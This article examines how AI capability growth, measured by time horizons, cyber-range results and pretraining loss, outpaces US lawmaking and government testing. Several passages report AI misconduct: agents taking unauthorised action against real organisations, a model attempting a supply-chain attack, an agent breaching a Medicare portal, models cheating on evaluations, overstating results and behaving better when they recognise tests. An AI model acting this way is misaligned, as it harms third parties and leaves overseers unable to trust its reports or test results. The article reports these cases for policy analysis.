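# The San Francisco–Washington policy gap: whether AI regulation can keep pace with frontier development

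## What the gap between San Francisco and Washington is

The San Francisco–Washington policy gap is the difference between how fast companies build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and how fast the United States government makes law about it. San Francisco stands for frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Washington stands for Congress, the president and the federal agencies. The labels are loose, since Google DeepMind is based in London and states also pass AI laws. But Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, and only the federal government can set one rule for the whole country.

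The gap raises the question of whether democratic lawmaking can respond to AI development in time. A rule can come too late to prevent a harm, or it can be outdated when it passes because developers changed their methods while the bill was in committee. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives an example of how rules become outdated. Some existing rules apply only to models above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation. Developers have since found that they can also improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, and a training threshold does not count that computation.

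### Three parts of the delay

Legal lag is the time from the appearance of a capability or harm to an enforceable rule about it. It has three parts:

L = R + D + I

Recognition time (R) is how long officials take to learn that the capability or harm exists. Decision time (D) runs from that recognition to the adoption of a law or order. Implementation time (I) runs from adoption to the day someone can enforce the duties. The scheme comes from economic policy. When a recession starts, months pass before it appears in the statistics, more months before a legislature agrees on a tax cut, and still more before the cut takes effect.

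Each part has its own start and end date, so a researcher can measure each separately. Decision time ends with a vote or a signature, and implementation time ends when the duties apply and an authority can punish breaches. Both dates are public, though the second is sometimes in a timetable at the back of the law, where it is easy to miss. The very first date is the hardest to establish because developers usually learn of a new capability before anyone else. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers keep much of their internal testing private and run internal systems more capable than anything on sale.

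Splitting the lag into parts also shows which part a remedy would shorten. An executive order may cut decision time to weeks, but it does not help officials learn what the newest model can do. Government testing before release shortens recognition time but does not speed up Congress.

The actual process is more complicated than the sum. The European Union's AI Act is the standard example, described in Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The European Commission's 2021 draft dealt with AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in December 2023 negotiators were still fighting over whether the law should cover the most capable general-purpose models. For chatbots, then, the lag began partway through the legislative process. One statute can have a different lag for every capability it touches,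 and a capability that arrives partway through can reopen questions the drafters thought they had settled.

How long the decision and implementation stages last depends heavily on the kind of legal instrument:

- A **statute** needs majorities in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two thirds of each house to override a veto. Major statutes usually take years. Only a later statute can repeal one, though a court can strike it down.
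- An **agency rule** comes from a body such as the Commerce Department, acting within powers that a statute gives it. The agency must normally publish a draft and answer public comments, which often takes a year or more. A later administration can reverse the rule by going through the same procedure, and Congress or a court can also void it.
- An **executive order** needs only the president, who can issue one in days. It chiefly directs the government's own agencies and cannot create powers that neither the Constitution nor a statute provides. The next president can revoke it just as fast.
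- A **voluntary commitment** is a company's own promise. The company can make it overnight and drop it overnight.

Policy instruments that can be adopted quickly are mostly fragile. Developers still manage AI risk largely through voluntary commitments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and only a few jurisdictions that had begun to make such practices legal duties. European law has an intermediate option, the delegated act, which lets the European Commission amend certain parts of a law without new legislation. It takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council of member governments objects. Emborg wanted the AI Act to use this power widely, but conceded that it somewhat reduces democratic legitimacy.

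### Collingridge, the pacing problem and the evidence dilemma

The worry that law trails technology is much older than frontier AI. Most later writers refer back to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy. As *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains, Collingridge started from the premise that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it does or will do harm and can still change it. These two conditions seldom hold at once, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows enough to justify it, and by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

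Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but it could not have foreseen smog or the effects of leaded petrol. Decades later the effects were obvious, but other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

Collingridge thought prediction hopeless and favored decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Croy reasonably objects that ease of correction costs money, and in 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution any better than they could have predicted the pollution. A planner who knows nothing cannot tell how much to spend on flexibility. Croy's own answer is that the ignorance is not total, since forecasts improve by degrees and people can act on partial ones. Testing a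 model for dangerous capabilities before release is an attempt at a partial forecast, but so far a shaky one. Bengio and colleagues report that test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use.

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that people cite Collingridge's famous sentence about the dilemma and skip the rest, including his advice to keep several technical options open and to build systems that tolerate error. They also stress his political aim of moving control over technology away from established interests and towards people usually excluded from decisions. On that reading, a rule's speed is only part of what matters, and a rule that the regulated companies wrote themselves would not count as control even if it came quickly.

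The phrase "pacing problem" became common later. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, used it for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. The three editors taught at Arizona State University, and they had nanotechnology and biotechnology in mind as much as computing. They argued that technology was accelerating while lawmaking, if anything, was slowing down, with legislatures gridlocked and agencies held up by their own procedures. As a result, some technologies were governed by obsolete rules and others by none. In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland gives the example of privacy law, where drafters describe a technology as it exists at one moment and the technology then changes. Askland also rejects the idea that society should simply get used to the gap, arguing that law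 works by applying principles to facts and cannot do so well when the facts are wrong.

The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma are different problems, though people often confuse them. The pacing problem concerns how fast law changes relative to technology, while Collingridge's dilemma concerns how much regulators know about a technology and how much they can still change it. The dilemma would remain even if a legislature could pass a law in an afternoon. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, treat the pacing problem as compounding the dilemma. They also warn that detailed rules for a young technology risk locking early assumptions into law.

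The most recent version, specific to AI, is what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers must choose between acting before they understand a risk well and waiting until it may be too late to act. Acting early can entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma partly to the different speeds of AI development and lawmaking. The best systems can become markedly more capable in a few months, whereas a major law usually takes years to get from first draft to application.

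This is harsher than the dilemma Collingridge described. People could learn about cars by waiting, because the car of 1930 was similar enough to the car of 1920 that much of what they learned from studying one applied to the other. But a careful study of a frontier model may describe a system that its developer has already replaced. The safety report makes no policy recommendations, and the dilemma as it stands doesn't favour either haste or delay.

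### What each city believes

The gap between San Francisco and Washington is partly a difference in speed, which more staff and shorter procedures could do much to reduce. People in the two cities also disagree about what is happening and what deserves attention first.

Rinehart's *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (2024), published on a site of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes "two cultures" in AI policy. The one in Washington and the statehouses focuses on regulatory scope, legislation and litigation. The one around San Francisco focuses on safety, risk and alignment (whether AI systems do what people intend). Rinehart based this on about a dozen meetings with people new to AI policy, many with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Most had firm dates in mind for the arrival of artificial general intelligence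 (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks. Nearly all said they were mainly motivated by the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

Rinehart thought technologists' poor understanding of politics was a bigger problem than politicians' poor understanding of technology, which is the common joke. Only one person in those meetings knew of the free-speech objections to AI regulation under the First Amendment, and had read about them in Rinehart's own work. Few seemed to care that SB 1047, a Californian bill on the most advanced models, would in Rinehart's view probably fail in court. A dozen conversations is a small sample, and Rinehart opposed the bill. The observation still bears on legal lag, because a bill's implementation is delayed indefinitely when a court blocks it.

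Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, named San Francisco's view of AI the "San Francisco Consensus." His essay *The San Francisco Consensus*, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), argues that the people leading AI development disagree publicly about almost everything but share three premises (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). They believe that ever-larger models will keep producing rapid progress; that the timeline is much shorter than people used to expect, with many expecting superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) within two to five years; and that the benefits to humanity will be unprecedented. Heads of AI companies made similar predictions in 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AI with all human cognitive abilities was three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said "powerful AI" was two to three years away.

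Schmidt's own figures need some care, since they refer to different events:

| Occasion | What Schmidt dated | Time given |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, July 2025 | A transformed world | About 3 years for many builders, about 6 for Schmidt |
| Harvard, December 2025 | AI that learns on its own | 4 years |
| Abundance Summit, March 2026 | Superintelligence, as San Francisco expects it | 2 to 3 years |

The Paris figures come from RAISE Summit's *AI and the Genesis of a New Epoch*, the organiser's summary of the talk, and the Harvard one from The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*. In the March conversation, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Schmidt added that AI was not yet improving itself without people. He explained the label by saying that everyone in San Francisco believes this, "everyone I know, anyway", so the evidence is the opinion of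 people he knows. Schmidt has also started a data-centre company, so he is not a detached observer. The essay concedes that a consensus need not be true, that Silicon Valley was far too optimistic about the internet in the 2000s, and that the view is not universal there, let alone in Europe or China.

Still, the belief changes how people see the same delay. If a federal law takes four years from first notice to enforcement, someone who expects superintelligence in three years will think the law comes too late, while someone who expects it in twenty, or never, will see an ordinary statute with plenty of time for amendment. Schmidt has put the first view to governments directly. Sadki (2025) reports his message from the Paris talk in *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*: "You're not prepared for it."

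Washington is arguably the city that takes AGI most seriously after San Francisco, according to jasmi.news' *my week with the AI populists*. Its writer, Jasmine Sun, lives among San Francisco's technologists and spent a week in Washington in early 2026. Sun recalled that the first American controls on chip exports came before ChatGPT. But the two cities had different starting points. "Every conversation here starts with damage control," Sun wrote of Washington, where people wanted to talk about data centres near houses, and about teenagers and companion chatbots. Meanwhile, friends at the AI companies told Sun that there was no time to deal with policy because everything was moving too fast. Sun also noted that each side had little experience of the other's life. Senator Josh Hawley, who was pursuing aggressive regulation, had not used ChatGPT until the previous December, and Sun wondered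 how many San Francisco engineers had ever held a job outside software.

This evidence comes from one writer's week of coffees and dinners, but it suggests a difficulty that the formula for legal lag obscures. An official can learn of a new capability promptly and still rank it below electricity bills. In that case decision time is long even though recognition time is short, and more testing will not shorten it.

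Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*, from April 2026, says Silicon Valley and Washington often speak different languages. It quotes Nand Mulchandani, a former CIA chief technology officer, as saying, "Both coasts think that they're in charge." OpenAI had just published proposals ranging from tax reform to a four-day week, and Anthropic was asking for more transparency and government evaluation of models. Axios judged such ideas unlikely to get through Congress, and suspected that the companies knew this and could later claim to have warned Washington. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Axios that the company was concentrating on the states, where it saw a better chance of success.

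## How fast frontier AI changes and when government finds out

How much a two-year legal lag matters depends on how much frontier models change between 2026 and 2028. Lawmakers need a measure of progress to estimate that change, but AI capability has no natural unit. The most widely used substitute, from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures capability in human working time.

### Time horizons

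A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a set success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has a set of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals in those fields to do most of them, and averages the times of the people who succeed. (For the rest it relies on estimates.) It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, roughly of this form:

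p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/β), which is always shorter.

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Success also varies by task, so a two-hour horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR times people who are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone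 who already knew the project would probably need less time.

Horizons have grown exponentially, and newer estimates show faster growth. In March 2025, METR first estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, which cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, a little over four months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs a similar measurement on cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that the institute's estimated doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two models released that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends. AISI also calculated a doubling time of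 4.2 months from METR's software data since late 2024.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. For software and security work, a reasonable estimate of the doubling time is roughly four months.

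*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data instead of an exponential, and argues that the recent surge comes from a single change, the addition of reasoning (training models to work through a problem before they answer). Epoch AI, a research group, also found that progress sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived, on three of four metrics. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. METR rejects S-curves for now because it has seen no slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. Growth will presumably level off at some point, but AISI's results from spring 2026, after the S-curve paper came out in February, were above the trend.

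A more immediate problem is that the tests are becoming too easy. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI capped each task at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). AISI says that success rates without the cap are too high for it to calculate a horizon. The published trend therefore shows only how models perform under a token limit.

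### How many doublings fit into a law

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) during a legal process that takes T months. At d = 4, it doubles six times in a 24-month process and ends up 64 times longer. If the best model could do two-hour tasks when a senator introduced a bill, the best model when the duties took effect 24 months later could do 128-hour tasks, or more than three weeks of full-time work.

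| Length of legal process | d = 4 months | d = 4.7 months | d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 times | 6 times | 3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 34 times | 11 times |
| 48 months | 4,096 times | about 1,190 times | 116 times |

The multiples are extremely sensitive to d. Moving from 4 months to 4.7 nearly halves the two-year figure and cuts the four-year figure by more than two thirds, and the data are not precise enough to distinguish between the two values. AISI found that leaving out a single model could shift its 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0. The number of doublings over four years varies much less. It is 12, 10 or 7, depending on d, and in each case the models in use when a statute takes effect are several generations newer than the ones its drafters had seen.

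When a model's horizon grows 64-fold, its improvement depends on the task, so no single multiple, including 64, describes its gain in capability. With the curve's β set to 1 for simplicity, a rise in the horizon from 2 hours to 128 raises the model's chance of completing a two-hour task from 50% to about 98%, making it almost twice as reliable on that task. Its chance of completing a 128-hour task rises from under 2% to 50%, a more than thirtyfold gain.

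Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that nobody has a proper scale for AI capability, on which each additional unit would mean the same amount of improvement, as each additional degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Benchmarks measure things related to capability, but the relation can be badly distorted. Even a scale like Celsius would not support a claim such as "twice as capable", because 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

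Horizons also depend on the type of work, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. A computer can score most of METR's own tasks, which makes the models look more capable than they are. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

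In *The Coming AI Backlash*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, McGuire argues that AI will be the most important issue in the presidential election of November 2028. McGuire projects that the best models will by then be "250 times more capable than those of today". The projection assumes a doubling every four months and treats horizon and capability as the same thing. Eight doublings give a 256-fold increase and take 32 months, so the count would have to start in March 2026. The article cites news from April 2026, and counting from that month gives 31 months and about a 215-fold increase. Over the same 31 months, AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months gives a 97-fold increase, and METR's original seven months gives a 22-fold increase.

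So the arithmetic is roughly right if you accept its premise, but the quantity that grows is the length of tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), one of the two studies McGuire relies on, tested models on thousands of text-based tasks from ordinary jobs and had experienced workers judge the results. It found broad gains across tasks of all lengths, and concluded that "governments still have a window to build institutions" to deal with disruption to jobs. McGuire thinks the window is closing fast. The effects on voters also depend on how quickly employers adopt the technology, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that costs and organisational frictions may slow adoption. McGuire's case for early legislation does not depend on the figure of 250, since eight doublings of task length by election day would be startling enough.

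### The UK network tests, April to December 2026

The raw results of AISI's network attack tests show the change. AISI gives a model initial access to a simulated company network, called a cyber range, and asks it to take over the rest. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment.

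By May, Anthropic had given AISI a later version of the same model. AISI reported that it took over the networks The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI had stressed in April that these networks were small and weakly defended, and it began building harder ones.

The hardest range is Zero Energy, which AISI built with SpecterOps, a security firm. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, whereas this one follows many recommended security practices and has no deliberate way in. It took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke in the first time AISI tested them. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, according to Constantin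 (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete.

AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards switched off, which a member of the public could not do, and with no human defenders trying to stop the models. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Still, AISI's tests went from a first partial success on a soft target to complete success on a hardened one in about eight months, less time than an agency often needs for a single rule. Price also affects who could do this. Constantin reports that the median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

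### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Another measure looks at models before they are finished. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems and behaving as the developer wants. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen:

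loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

The formula averages the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each of the N tokens xᵢ that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is the exponential of this average.

Developers rarely publish their models' pretraining loss. OpenAI's chief scientist did so on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), acknowledging that it would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Two days later, in an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural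 logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a fairly mundane explanation for the steep stretch of progress. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this explanation, OpenAI is making up for delayed progress, and the pace will slow once it has caught up. gw does not claim to know this is true, only that any other explanation has to improve on it.

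Two broader capability indices continued on trend and do not show the break, according to a METR note of 5 December summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggests, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Capability can also rise while loss stays the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss leaves out entirely, as Anthropic's chief science officer stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The sevenfold figure describes one company's models on one set of code, and dividing the four-month doubling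 time by seven would be a mistake.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

The doubling calculation holds the doubling time, d, constant. If AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI, d could shrink while a bill is still in committee.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The 26% share also doesn't measure how much faster research became. If Claude did its share instantly and everyone else worked as before, the work would take 74% as long, making research about 1.35 times faster. A larger speed-up would require AI to accelerate the human-led work too.

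AI may already be speeding up its own development. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a METR research note, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher gets done. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on non-public evidence, which Anthropic had the right to redact before publication. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase.

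Mowshowitz, a prominent commentator on AI, takes this to mean that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI without people) less than a year away. METR's report is much more tentative. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible readings. Outsiders therefore cannot check the reasoning, although METR was free to publish its overall conclusions. In an earlier review in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

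Results are worse when a model has to come up with the idea itself. In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test in which models had thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. METR's November update had a similar result. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

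These findings are consistent if AI now does much of the coding and experimenting in the labs but seldom supplies new ideas. That can still shorten the doubling time, because much of AI research consists of running experiments. But METR's estimate doesn't justify halving it, because the twofold figure refers to an index of benchmark scores, not to time horizons. If horizons doubled every two months, a 24-month process would span twelve doublings instead of six.

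### How long officials take to find out

Developers test and use new models internally before release, so officials depend on what the companies choose to disclose. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. Governments and the public received this early and useful warning because OpenAI ran the tests, applied its own definition and decided to publish.

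Independent measurement usually comes later. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation, and skips some releases for lack of capacity. AISI sometimes tests models before launch. Its staff spent four days in mid-November 2026 on an early build of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Constantin, and OpenAI launched the model about a week later. The public learned the results on 1 December, when the model was already in use. Officials also cannot rely on launches to spot jumps in capability. The checkpoint of Mythos Preview that took over Cooling Tower was only a later version of a model AISI had already assessed, and AISI concluded that notable jumps do not always require a new release.

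Some information takes much longer to come out. METR dates the break in OpenAI's loss series to February 2026, but OpenAI didn't publish the series until late November. An official who wanted to know whether pretraining had sped up would have had to wait about nine months or ask OpenAI, which might not have answered.

Officials can also fail to notice harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Recognition alone took about three months, or three quarters of a doubling at d = 4, before officials could start deciding what to do. Some American states now require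 developers to report serious incidents, which is meant to shorten this delay.

In 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. The government did not depend on a company to report this, because its own testers were running the evaluation. AISI published an incident report and, in October, an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others install).

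### What government testers can do

Only a few governments have people who can run such tests. In the United States, they work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI and AISI have worked together since 2024, when their governments agreed to test models jointly and share access. Late that year they examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI reports that in July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and concluded that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability. The comparison is useful to Washington because no American company can be relied on to judge impartially how far behind a foreign rival is.

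AISI is the larger of the two. In December, the UK government (2025) described AISI's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and it says its senior recruits include people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An exemption from the usual civil service pay limits helps it hire them. It also announced an office in San Francisco, which would bring it closer to AI developers. In its first two years, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems. It examines how models could help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, how persuasive they are, how easily users can get round their safeguards, and whether they sabotage work or escape from test environments.

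Government testers' access to models depends mostly on the companies' goodwill. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration, and in December 2025 it signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for testing top models before release. Testers can learn a lot this way, but the company decides which version they get and when.

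Even with good access, test results can be hard to interpret. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. It has also shown that letting a model use more computation changes its measured capability, and even how fast the frontier appears to move. Researchers at METR compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models can increasingly distinguish between the two, often because the setting looks fake. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, a problem that more staff would not solve.

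Testers also have limited time, because capabilities spread to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. In mid-2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If that continues, a government that finds a dangerous capability in a closed model has perhaps half a year before open-weight models have it too and the government can no longer contain it by working with one company. AISI cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the most recent jumps.

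### Technical expertise in Congress

CAISI and AISI belong to the executive branches of their governments. Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* tells its history. Congress created the office in 1972. Committee chairs asked for studies, a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators approved them, and the office produced some 750 reports in 23 years. It closed in 1995 after Newt Gingrich and other Republicans pushed for smaller government. At the time it cost $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money.

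The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, took over part of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 2019 it set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute called the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Zach Graves, a longtime advocate of reviving the OTA, estimates that a modern equivalent would cost close to $100 million a year. Congress could easily afford that, but voters tend to think it already has too many staff, and few members want to argue otherwise.

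For now, Congress relies on outsiders for its knowledge of AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff come with requests such as "my boss wants to do something on AI" without further direction. His organisation trains conservative staff and takes policymakers to San Francisco to meet AI companies. Other programmes place technologists in members' offices, though critics say these fellowships are too often tied to the industry. The companies also give briefings, and staff who have nobody else to ask will learn about new capabilities from the firms that sell them. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million and Meta spent $26 million.

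Germany kept its parliamentary technology office, which published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT came out. This is one of the few cases where a legislature's recognition time can be measured. Six months is respectable for a parliament, but it is one and a half doublings at d = 4. A revived OTA would not have its own test networks either, but it could tell members which of the companies' claims to doubt. That might save more time in committee than in recognition.

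Congress members' views on the longer-term prospect are hard to establish. In *What Washington Says About AGI* (January 2026), LessWrong user zroe1 tried to do so. For a few hundred dollars, zroe1 had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for every member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China. zroe1 plotted the scores against a standard measure of political ideology.

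Few members of Congress had publicly taken AGI seriously, and those who had were spread across the political spectrum. The parties differed on existential risk only at the extremes, and both were preoccupied with China. The plots leave out 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, because Claude found no substantial statements about AI from them.

zroe1 warns that the summaries are subjective and noisy, that politicians change their minds, and that AI wrote much of the code with little checking. One model chose the quotations and another graded them, so an error at either step would look like a politician's opinion. Public statements are also a poor guide to what someone has understood in a private briefing. The survey came out three months before AISI reported the first takeover of The Last Ones, and members may well have more to say now.

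## How AI bills move through Congress and where they stop

A Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by its last day expires. A sponsor who still wants the bill passed has to reintroduce it under a new number and start the process over. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027.

Of the roughly 16,000 bills introduced in the previous Congress (2023–24), 274 became law, fewer than one in fifty. AI bills have fared worse in the current Congress, which had passed one of the 145 introduced by late February 2026, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. That one was presumably the Take It Down Act of May 2025, on sexual images published without consent. These counts understate how much Congress gets done, because members introduce many bills only to take a position and Congress often passes the text of one bill inside another.

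The bills that do pass take anything from days to years, so an average is of little use. Four technology laws give an idea of the range:

| Law | Introduced | Became law | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act (federal AI research) | March 2020 | January 2021 | 10 months |
| CHIPS and Science Act (subsidies for chip factories) | June 2020 | August 2022 | 26 months |
| Forced sale of TikTok | March 2024 | April 2024 | under 2 months |
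| Take It Down Act | June 2024 | May 2025 | 11 months |

In official records, the Take It Down Act took only four months, because the count restarts with each Congress and sponsors reintroduced the bill in January 2025. The TikTok figure also understates how long Congress took, since members had been introducing other bills against the app since 2022. Ten or eleven months is probably a fair guess for a technology bill with broad support. If time horizons double every four months, they double between two and three times while such a bill is pending.

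### Where the time goes

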